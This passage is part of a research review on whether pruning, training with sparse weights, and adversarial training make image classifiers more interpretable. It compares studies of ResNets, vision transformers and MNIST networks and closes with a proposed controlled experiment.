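Most of the weights in such networks are therefore unnecessary for accuracy. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered how removing them might affect interpretability. The extra weights might hide a simpler function, which pruning would expose. But a network with fewer weights might have to compress its concepts, which would make them harder to recognize. Or pruning might have no effect on interpretability until it starts to reduce accuracy.

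### Counting units that match human concepts

Frankle and Bau pruned a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with a variant of the lottery ticket procedure that resets weights to their values from early in training. They then examined 2,048 units near the end of the network with a method called network dissection. It marks the areas of each photograph where a unit is most active, using a threshold that the unit exceeds 0.5% of the time. It then compares these areas with areas that people have labeled as a particular color, texture, object or scene:

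$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept is above 0.05. In three networks trained from different random starting weights, the number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they covered stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained. Accuracy also held until that point, and further pruning reduced both accuracy and interpretability. Objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts. Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights a network does not need for accuracy also make no difference to its interpretability.

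With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So slightly over half of the original interpretable units kept their concept, even though the network had retrained almost from the beginning.

The test is lenient. If a unit's active areas and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels and share only 100 of them, the overlap is 100/1,900, or 0.053, and the unit passes. The unit would still pass if it responded just as strongly to something unrelated. Pruning could therefore have made units more or less polysemantic without changing the count.

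A different measure also showed no significant effect of removing weights in GoogLeNet, the older ImageNet network. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed individual weights, whole filters or input channels, and retrained most of the networks for 50 passes through the data. They scored units with an automated version of the image-matching test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which a program judges how similar the images are. The average score did not correlate significantly with the share of weights removed (correlation of 0.092).

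This null result is weak evidence, because the score has problems that could make it miss a real improvement. It hardly distinguished working networks from broken ones. Networks pruned without retraining were right about 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, yet some still scored high. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network that mainly distinguishes colors could have predictable units and still be useless as a classifier. More strangely, the score was consistently low in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class and should be easy to match with photographs of that class.

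### Light and heavy pruning in one network

Pruning may help up to a point and then do harm. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, applied the lottery ticket procedure to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% as they removed up to 70% of the weights. Light pruning made attribution maps sparser, as measured by the Gini index. The index peaked at about 10% pruning for the plain gradient and about 20% for integrated gradients, then leveled off.

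Suwal and colleagues also tested whether the maps pointed to pixels that mattered to the network. They removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps from neighboring pixels and measured how fast accuracy fell, without retraining the network. The plain gradient did best at 20% pruning. Integrated gradients hardly changed up to 20% and did best at 50–70%, even though the researchers thought the maps looked noisier again at those levels.

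To look inside the network, they used CRAFT on images that the network classified as parachutes. CRAFT cuts the images into patches and describes the activations for each patch as a sum of a few recurring patterns, or concepts. It then varies the strength of each concept to see how much the output depends on it. In the original network, the main concepts were brightly colored canopies against clear sky. These concepts remained recognizable after 10–20% pruning. From 30% on, canopies increasingly appeared together with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures, and at 70% most concepts were mixed or irrelevant.

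Suwal and colleagues suggest that heavy pruning forces unrelated patterns to share activations, which would fit the view that superposition grows when a network is short of capacity. However, they judged the concepts by eye and for a single class. Frankle and Bau saw no such decline at 70% pruning in a larger network. Findings on heatmaps are mixed too. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) describes earlier work in which the highlighted pixels shifted from objects to the background as a network became sparser, and mentions reports that both accuracy and perceived explainability improve at some sparsity levels.

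### A vision transformer examined at four levels

The broadest test is *Sparse but Not Simpler*, which compares DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with pruned copies of it. The first version, from March 2026, relied mainly on a pruning method called Wanda. Wanda scores the weight from input *j* to neuron *i* by its size times the overall size of that input across sample images:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

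For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of about 10 adds 1 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 0.1 adds only 0.05. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, and Wanda would remove the second. After pruning, the researchers fine-tuned each copy for two passes through the training data. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed and to 61.5% with 90% removed, so the first version concentrated on 70%.

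The study measured how well each neuron's activation separates one class from the rest, how widely its activity is spread over classes, how much its response varies within a class, and how much the class score depends on the most important neurons. None of these changed consistently with pruning. Directions from sparse autoencoders were also no more specific to a class in the pruned networks.

Circuits were the exception. For each of 100 classes, the researchers used a search like Gao and colleagues' to find the nodes a network needs to recognize the class. The table shows the average circuit. The table's last column is the share of edges divided by the share of weights that survived pruning.

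| Weights removed | Nodes in circuit | Edges, as share of the dense network's | Edges, as share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 39.8% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 12.9% | 43.1% |

At 70% pruning, circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges than those in the dense network and were about as accurate. Pruning removed 70% of the edges throughout the network, so a circuit with the same nodes would have had about 3.3 times fewer. The reduction was smaller because the pruned network's circuits included more nodes.

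The largest jump in nodes came with the first 10% of pruning, which hardly affects accuracy. Fine-tuning could explain the jump, since every pruned network was fine-tuned and the dense one was not. A revised version of the study added a control, a dense network fine-tuned in the same way without pruning. In the table, separation is 0.5 for a neuron that does not distinguish a class from the others and 1 for a neuron that distinguishes it perfectly. The insertion score is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are added to a blank image in order of their attribution, and the deletion score is the average as pixels are removed from the image in the same order. A good attribution map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

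| Measure | Dense | Dense, fine-tuned | 70% pruned, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by autoencoder | 99.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Separation of classes by neurons | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Insertion | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |
| Insertion divided by confidence | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 |
| Deletion | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.180 |

Fine-tuning changed several of these measures more than pruning did. It accounts for more than half of the autoencoder's loss of accuracy. It also explains why attribution maps had seemed to improve with light pruning, which the first version attributed to pruning acting as a mild regularizer. Fine-tuning made the network more confident, which raises the insertion score whether or not the map is better. The lower deletion score after pruning is also misleading, because removing pixels in random order lowered the pruned network's confidence more too. Compared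 with the fine-tuned control, pruning made neurons slightly better at separating classes, but in a second transformer, DeiT-B, it made them slightly worse.

### Circuits at equal accuracy

The revised version also requires each circuit to copy the network's own decision about whether an image belongs to a class, because circuits trained on the correct labels could learn rules the network does not use. When the researchers pruned for circuits that assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, they found circuits that did this with 92.9% accuracy. These resemble the nonsense circuits that Drori found in language models. The researchers also stopped the network's rescaling step from amplifying the few nodes left in a circuit, and compared circuits that matched their networks' decisions equally well.

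Under these conditions, a circuit in the dense network used about 15% of the nodes. Circuits in networks with 70% or 90% of their weights removed used 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. Circuits in the dense network contained 22.8% of its weights, and those in the pruned networks contained 23.7% to 24.8% of the remaining weights. The circuits in pruned networks therefore have fewer weights only because pruning removed weights throughout the network.

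The small increase in nodes depends partly on the method. When the rescaling step could amplify, the circuits in the pruned networks were 0.2 points smaller at 70% and 2.3 points smaller at 90%, though neither difference was statistically clear. Sorting the training images by class instead of shuffling them raised the apparent increase at 90% from 1.5 to 6.1 points. The safer conclusion is that pruning did not clearly concentrate the computation in fewer nodes.

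The circuits do identify weights that matter for a class. The researchers pruned 70% of the weights without fine-tuning, then restored those inside one class's circuit, about 3.6% of the weights in the transformer's layers. Average accuracy on the class rose from 70% to 84%. In another test, restoring weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage to the class, while restoring the same number outside it undid 8%.

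The first version suggested that circuits need more nodes because pruning spreads each class over more neurons. The revised version found no sign of this at 70%. In the early layers, a simple classifier using the eight most informative neurons recognized a class about as well in the pruned network as in the fine-tuned dense one (0.880 against 0.884, on the same scale as separation).

Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that the neurons split more cleanly into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which its authors later replaced with two other papers, reports a similar effect in small fully connected networks. But despite this modularity, the vision transformer's circuits for related classes, such as two birds, did not become more distinct from its circuits for unrelated ones.

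### Why networks trained to be sparse gave better results

Part of the disagreement comes from how circuit size is measured. *Sparse but Not Simpler* isolates this effect, since the same circuits look much smaller when measured by weights and slightly larger when measured by nodes. The choice of measure probably explains some of Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold difference, but not all of it, because Drori still found smaller circuits in most of the sparsely trained models when counting nodes. However, Drori's main comparison allowed the rescaling step to amplify the remaining nodes, so its node counts are not fully comparable with those in *Sparse but Not Simpler*.

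The models also differ greatly in sparsity. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, while the sparsest vision transformer keeps 1 in 10. Wanda removes the same share of every neuron's input weights, so a neuron in one of DeiT-III's MLP layers still has about 230 of its 768 inputs at 70% pruning and about 77 at 90%. Both are too many for anyone to easily describe the neuron by listing its connections.

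Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of the degree of sparsity in networks trained to be sparse by comparing models of the same size, and the sparser models had smaller circuits. Pruned networks have not been tested at high enough sparsity to tell whether the same is true of them. Raising the share of weights removed from 70% to 90% did not clearly reduce the number of nodes, and accuracy is already poor at 90%. Pruning also cannot add neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues could widen their models.

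The evidence is mixed on whether it matters when weights are removed. In the lottery ticket procedure, the network retrains almost from the beginning with few weights, and Frankle and Bau still found no increase in the number of interpretable units. Training with sparse weights is therefore not enough, at least on their measure and with 10% or more of the weights left. But training a dense network had already determined which connections remained. In Gao and colleagues' method, a weight set to zero can become nonzero again, so the pattern of connections can change along with the features.

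The closest comparison of early and late sparsity is Yan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 Small. With about a third of the weights left, circuits were at least as good when the model became sparse after training as when it became sparse earlier. However, their method also inserts new units into each layer, so timing was not the only difference.

Sparsity added after training can work in a form other than pruning. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained finished language models further with a penalty on attention between tokens. The resulting circuits used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges, so sparsity probably doesn't have to be present from the start to give small circuits. But the penalty acts on which tokens exchange information, not on the weights, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary pruning.

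How the task affects these results is still a guess. Closing a quotation mark takes one fact from one earlier token, while recognizing a bird in a photograph may take hundreds of weak cues, which a neuron with few connections cannot gather. No experiment has changed the task while keeping the network, the degree of sparsity and the measure the same. An easy first test would be to prune a dense model trained on Python code and look for its quotation-mark circuit. If that circuit became as small as the one in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the poor results with pruning would more likely be due to the use of photographs than to the way the network became sparse. If it stayed large, the reverse would be true.

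## Whether the effects appear in small MNIST classifiers

A digit classifier is small enough for a person to look at most of its weights, so it should be easy to test on MNIST whether sparsity or adversarial training makes a network more interpretable. Informal attempts have had limited success. Controlled experiments have found clearer gradients and more realistic altered digits, but they did not test whether people understand individual neurons any better.

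### Pruning a network to 539 weights

In an informal experiment from 2020, researchers pruned a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. Before pruning, the network had 26,432 weights and classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. The researchers applied the lottery ticket procedure until 539 weights (about 2%) remained, which lowered accuracy to 90.5%. They drew the remaining computation as a graph, with a point for each input and operation and a line for each value passed between them. The graph had 963 points and 1,173 lines, and the researchers could learn little from it.

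Pictures of the first layer helped more. Each first-layer neuron has 784 weights, which form a 28-by-28 image. Some of these images showed a recognizable shape, while others looked like random pixels. Since a picture can show 784 weights as easily as ten, there was little to gain from pruning this layer. The researchers therefore left it dense and pruned the other two layers harder. Accuracy was 93.5%, and the graph for each digit now fit in one clear diagram.

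This second network kept about 95% of its weights, nearly all of them in the first layer, yet it was easier to follow than the network with 539 weights. The diagrams showed, for example, that a bright pixel in the middle of the image counts against a 0. The score for a 2 was always −2.39, so the network's output was "2" whenever every other score was lower. What each first-layer neuron detected was less clear than before. The researchers concluded that the number of weights is probably not the best measure of how interpretable a network is.

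The approach failed for a convolutional network. The researchers pruned its three convolutional layers and its output layer to 187 weights in total, which left it only 80% accurate. Even then, the graph for the digit 7 alone had 1,659 points. A 3-by-3 filter fits into a 28-by-28 image in 676 positions, so a single nonzero weight in the first layer can produce hundreds of connections in the graph.

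One reader of the experiment noticed that the fully connected network mostly worked by ruling digits out, and that it seemed to exploit how MNIST's makers centered each digit on its center of gravity. Suppose a 1 and a 7 are both 20 pixels tall. The 1's center of gravity is halfway up, so it reaches 10 pixels below the center of the frame. The 7 has more ink near the top, so its center of gravity is higher. If it is 7 pixels from the top, the 7 reaches 13 pixels below the center. A neuron can then tell a 7 from a 1 by checking for ink near the bottom edge, without detecting the 7's horizontal bar. Making a network more interpretable may therefore reveal a rule that no person would use.

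This experiment is weak evidence about sparsity in general. The researchers judged the graphs by eye and did not report repeating the experiment from other random starting weights. Their layers were also narrow, whereas Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits by making models wider without adding nonzero weights.

### Gradients after a one-step attack

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) compared the input gradients of several convolutional networks on MNIST and two other sets of small images. To them, the gradients looked only slightly clearer after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but much clearer after training that penalized the squared length of the loss gradient.

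The choice of attack probably explains much of this result. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3, and averaged the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that at large budgets this attack produces such a limited set of examples that the network learns to handle only those and stays vulnerable to PGD. Effective adversarial training should shrink a network's gradients, but in one of Ross and Doshi-Velez's comparisons, the adversarially trained network's gradients were about as large as the ordinary network's.

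The researchers also judged the gradients by eye and made no quantitative claim about them. In a pilot study, they showed 11 people digits that an attack had changed until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST, people agreed with the wrong answer for 16.4% of the images made for networks with the gradient penalty and 2.0% of those made for ordinary networks. The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

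An informal reproduction from 2020 trained a small convolutional network on MNIST using a better attack, PGD with an L2 budget, then followed the gradient to turn one digit into another. In the best case, a 5 lost its distinguishing parts and became a recognizable 0, while an otherwise identical network without adversarial training produced a much rougher, noisier 0. Most of the other examples from the robust network were still very noisy. Turning a 4 into a 0 usually went badly, and success seemed to depend on the digit's position in the frame. The reproduction includes no measurements or repeated training runs, so it shows that the effect can appear on MNIST but not how reliable it is.

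### Measuring altered digits

In a 2024 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Appachi Senthilkumar used a measurement instead of judging by eye. The four networks each had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. One was trained normally, and the other three were adversarially trained using PGD with L∞ budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3.

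The thesis used counterfactuals in its tests. These are images changed so that the network assigns them to a different, chosen class. A program made each one by following the gradient toward the chosen class, with a small penalty for moving far from the original image. Another term favored images that the network treats as typical of the class, so that the result would reflect what the network has learned. One version of the search stopped as soon as the network gave the new class a probability above 50%, just past the decision boundary. The other continued until the gradient had almost vanished or it had taken 1,000 steps.

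Appachi Senthilkumar then measured the average distance from each counterfactual to the 100 nearest real images of the chosen digit. The distance was based on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness instead of single pixels. A lower average means a more realistic digit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, budget 0.2 | Distance at the boundary | Distance after the full search |
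|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| Adversarial, 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |

This is the most direct positive result on plain MNIST. After the full search, the digits from all three robust networks were much closer to real ones. The weakest training accounted for about three quarters of the total drop in distance, although that network classified only 6.2% of images correctly under attack. A network can therefore produce far more realistic digits without being robust to large perturbations. At the decision boundary, the improvement was small and hardly depended on the budget.

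The experiment is controlled, since the networks differ only in their training. But the stated errors understate the uncertainty, because they come from five samples of 100 test images, not from five networks trained from different random weights. The distance may also drop because the black background has less static, even if the strokes are no better. The benefit did not extend to a table of housing data with eight inputs, where the full search produced less realistic examples for the robust networks than for the ordinary one.

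### What a robust MNIST network learns

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their adversarially trained MNIST networks and found a very simple first layer. Of its 32 filters, the networks used only three, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter does not compare neighboring pixels at all. For a pixel with brightness *x*, it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

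where *α* is the weight and −*β* is the bias. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3, which is still below the threshold, so the output stays at zero. The attacker can lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, which reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.2 but does not turn it off. The whole layer amounts to three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

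The second layer was also relatively sparse, and the last layer had uneven biases that made the network less likely to predict some digits than others. Mądry and colleagues suggest that those digits are easier to attack. They tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image. The thresholds therefore help the network resist attacks but are not enough on their own.

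*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same kind of filter in another MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks. Many of the network's 32 first-layer filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, had only one nonzero element. The study found no consistent relation between the number of such filters and how well a network performed.

In these networks, adversarial training made the weights sparse without any explicit penalty. The result is easy to describe, but the gain in interpretability is limited. The filters don't detect strokes or curves, so recognizing a digit is left to later layers, which are harder to explain. The thresholds can also make input gradients look more interpretable than the rest of the network is. If every threshold is above zero, a small change to a black pixel has no effect, so the gradient is nonzero only on the digit's strokes,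 whatever the later layers do. The gradient also can't show that the network would respond to a new stroke in an empty part of the image.

### Nearly binary pixels

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, argued that the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has little to do with recognizing digits the way people do. Most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white, so rounding each one to 0 or 1 before it enters the network removes most changes smaller than 0.5. They compared the adversarially trained network with an ordinary convolutional network, one that rounds its inputs in this way, and their own design, called analysis by synthesis.

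The table gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation that any of their attacks found. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

| Network | Accuracy, L∞ budget 0.3 | Median L∞ | Median L2 | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Rounded inputs | 64% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Adversarially trained | 88% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 8% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |

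Rounding alone gives the same median L∞ distance as adversarial training, though accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is lower. Neither method helps much against other kinds of attack. An L2 attacker can concentrate on a few pixels, and a change of 0.5 is enough to push a black or white pixel past a threshold of 0.5. An L2 budget of 1.5 allows this for nine pixels, because 9 × 0.5² = 1.5². The adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount.

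Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy against L2 attacks as large as 4.5, but they tested with PGD. PGD uses the gradient to decide how to change the image, so it gets stuck where a threshold makes the gradient zero, even if a larger change would fool the network. The attack that lowered the median to 1.4 uses only the network's outputs. A test of robustness on MNIST therefore needs at least one attack that does not rely on gradients.

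Schott and colleagues found that the smallest L2 changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were clearly visible but made little sense to them as changes from one digit to another. They could also start from random noise and make unrecognizable images that the network classified as a 1 with more than 90% confidence. The result for the smallest changes is consistent with the Delft thesis, which also found little improvement at the decision boundary, where such changes stop. The thesis obtained realistic digits only after a longer search with an additional term that favored images typical of the new class.

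Analysis by synthesis did much better on this test. It trains a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each model for the settings that best reproduce the image, starting from the best of 8,000 random points, and chooses the digit whose model fits best. The smallest changes that fooled it often produced an image that looked halfway between the old digit and the new one. This judgment was also made by eye, but it suggests that a network trained on MNIST can have meaningful adversarial examples.

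### Digits with an irrelevant patch

For plain MNIST, nobody knows exactly which pixels a good gradient should highlight. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, solved this problem with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both labels.

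Every network reached 99.99% accuracy and gave the same answer on almost every image when the patch was blacked out, so the patch had almost no effect on the answer. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the patch, while those of networks trained against L2 attacks highlighted only the digit. This held for a ResNet-18 and for a simple fully connected network.

Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this explanation, they put the digit in the top block of every image. The gradients of networks trained without adversarial training then highlighted the digit and not the patch.

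A simplified example shows how defending against attacks can make a classifier's gradient sparser. Suppose an image has five positions, one of which contains the label, +1 or −1, while the rest contain zero. A classifier that adds up all five positions is always right, and its gradient is 1 at every position. If an attacker can change each position by 0.35, the sum for a +1 label can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong answer. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35 and counting only how far other values fall outside that range. The attacker can then reduce the contribution of the label's position from 0.65 to 0.30 but cannot make the empty positions contribute anything. The gradient on the clean image is now 1 at the label's position and 0 at the others.

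Shah and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on data of this kind, with five additional positions that never held a signal. The ordinary networks had equal gradients at all the positions where a signal could occur, while networks trained at a budget of 0.35 highlighted only the position that held the signal. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for extremely wide networks, one of the solutions ordinary training can reach has this leakage.

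The thresholds in this example work like those in the first layer of a robust MNIST network. They improve the explanation here because the gradient no longer highlights places that are irrelevant to the current image. But both classifiers use the same five inputs and give the same answers on clean data, so the change in the gradient does not mean that the network has learned a different feature.

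Results on BlockMNIST, a controlled test with a known answer, clearly favor adversarial training. The fixed-position version also suggests that plain MNIST is less favorable because its digits are always centered, which leaves less leakage in ordinary networks for adversarial training to correct. Results are also positive on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image size as MNIST. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on it and scored their gradients with DiffROAR, a test they developed of how well a gradient ranks pixels. For most settings, the gradients of ordinary networks did no better than a random ranking. The gradients of robust networks did better, and improved further with larger training budgets.

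### Readable weights without attacks

MNIST networks can also become readable through a change in design. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the ReLU layer with a bilinear one. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. The score for a digit then depends only on products of pairs of inputs, and a symmetric matrix *Q* can hold all the coefficients. Standard linear algebra splits this matrix into separate patterns:

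$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each *v*ᵢ is a pattern, called an eigenvector, that a person can view as an image. The number *λ*ᵢ determines how strongly the pattern counts for or against the digit. For example, if a neuron multiplies *x*₁ + *x*₂ by *x*₁ − *x*₂, the product equals *x*₁² − *x*₂², so the first pixel counts for the digit and the second counts against it. A ReLU layer can't be rewritten exactly in this way.

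In the MNIST networks, only a small share of the patterns mattered, and many of these looked like parts of digits. The two strongest patterns supporting a 5 detected the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the lower part of the digit. The strongest patterns were similar when Pearce and colleagues retrained the network, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

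The patterns also depended on how the model was trained. Without regularization, they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits and reduced the number of patterns that mattered. Pearce and colleagues confirmed that the stray pixels were a weakness by building a mask by hand that changed only edge pixels lit in fewer than 1% of images. Adding it to test images caused many errors. They designed this attack from the weights alone, so its success shows that their reading of those weights was at least partly right.

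The strongest check used a task with a known rule, which was to decide whether an image resembled one particular 1 or its negative. A single pattern in the weights matched this rule. The experiments were controlled, and those measuring consistency used repeated training runs, but none included adversarial training. Pearce and colleagues also caution that a pattern is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. The patterns have to be perpendicular to one another, even if the features the network uses are not.

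Experiments with sparse autoencoders on MNIST are less relevant to this question, because they describe a finished network without changing it. *Interpretability as Compression* argues that making such a description as sparse as possible can mislead. An autoencoder could have a separate direction for each of the 60,000 training images, with only one active at a time, but identifying the image would explain nothing. The study instead looks for descriptions that are short overall, counting the information needed to specify which directions are active, and reports that the resulting MNIST features looked more interpretable.

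*Welcome to my AI safety project*, an informal course project, looked for superposition in an MNIST classifier with 49 hidden neurons. It used a second network to compress the neurons' activations into two numbers, and found many overlapping directions after adding a sparsity penalty. Because the penalty and the two-number layer were both part of the second network, the overlaps are not evidence that the classifier had superposition.

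### Why the results differ

A weak attack best explains the small effect that Ross and Doshi-Velez saw. It does not explain the noisy digits in the informal reproduction, which used PGD, and it is not relevant to pruning.

MNIST pixels are nearly binary, which explains why a network can gain L∞ robustness on MNIST with little change in what it recognizes. The thresholding filters, the success of rounding, and the strange adversarial examples all support this explanation. An experiment by Noack and colleagues is also consistent with it. Training gradients to match meaningless shuffled pictures gave most of the robustness on MNIST but very little on CIFAR-10. Photographs contain many shades between black and white, so a fixed threshold would destroy much of the image. Adversarial training on photographs may therefore have to change more of the network.

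MNIST may also have too little variety. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that networks tend to learn interpretable features if and only if their training data are varied enough. Centered digits on an empty background let a network rely on shortcuts such as ink near the bottom edge, so it may never need a general detector for curves or corners. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the diversity of the digits and then examined the neurons. The stroke patterns in bilinear networks show that MNIST has enough variety for at least some readable features. In BlockMNIST, varying the digit's position made ordinary gradients worse, though the hypothesis is about features rather than gradients.

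A network could be too small or too large to show the effects. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small convolutional networks with PGD at a budget of 0.3, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training worked. A network with two layers of 32 neurons might fail in the same way. A large network may have enough neurons to represent its features separately under ordinary training, which would leave little superposition to remove. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the narrowest MNIST networks and increased it in the widest, so a result at one width may not apply to another.

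The studies differ in their measures as well as their networks. A graph can be tangled even if its gradients are clean, and a realistic counterfactual is little evidence about any single neuron. Some measures also leave little room for improvement on MNIST. For example, Chalasani and colleagues' attributions are zero at every black pixel before adversarial training begins. The negative and positive reports mostly do not conflict, because they tested different things.

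### A fair test

A fair test would train the same networks in several ways and apply every measure to all of them. Four designs would cover the range in the existing reports: fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 32, 128 or 512 neurons, and the convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues. Each would have eight kinds of training:

- ordinary training;
- PGD training with 40 steps, at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 and L2 budgets of 1 and 2;
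- training with random noise, once with an L2 length of 2 and once with a length of about 4;
- training with a penalty on the input gradient.

Each combination would come in three versions: a dense network, a network pruned to 2% of its weights, and a network kept that sparse for at least the second half of training. Ten random seeds for each version would make 960 networks per dataset, which is practical only because the networks are small. The researchers would compare networks with similar clean accuracy and treat each seed, not each test image, as one observation. They would check robustness with PGD from several starting points and with an attack that uses only the network's outputs. They would keep networks that fail to learn in the results and count them as failures.

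Plain MNIST should be only one of the datasets. A second version could place the digits on smooth gray backgrounds of varying brightness, so that no single threshold separates ink from background. A third could shift, rotate and resize the digits to test the diversity hypothesis. BlockMNIST would provide images where the location of the informative region is known. An ordinary network with rounded inputs would be a useful control on plain MNIST, since it gains L∞ robustness without adversarial training.

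The measures should cover gradients, neurons and circuits separately. For gradients, researchers could calculate what share of the total gradient falls on the digit's block in BlockMNIST. For neurons, people who don't know how a network was trained could take the image-matching test of Zimmermann and colleagues, including its harder version with less extreme activations. For circuits, researchers could count the nodes needed to reproduce the network's decisions about one digit, then ask outsiders to use the circuit to predict the full network's answers on new images.

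If adversarial training improved only the gradients, it would clean up explanations without making the neurons easier to understand. If it also helped people predict neurons, but no more than random noise did, the worst-case attacks would be unnecessary. If the improvement appeared on gray backgrounds but not on plain MNIST, that would suggest that MNIST's binary pixels prevent it. If it appeared only with shifted and rotated digits, that would support the diversity hypothesis. For sparsity, the most informative comparison would be between pruned networks and networks that were sparse during training, with the same width and number of weights.
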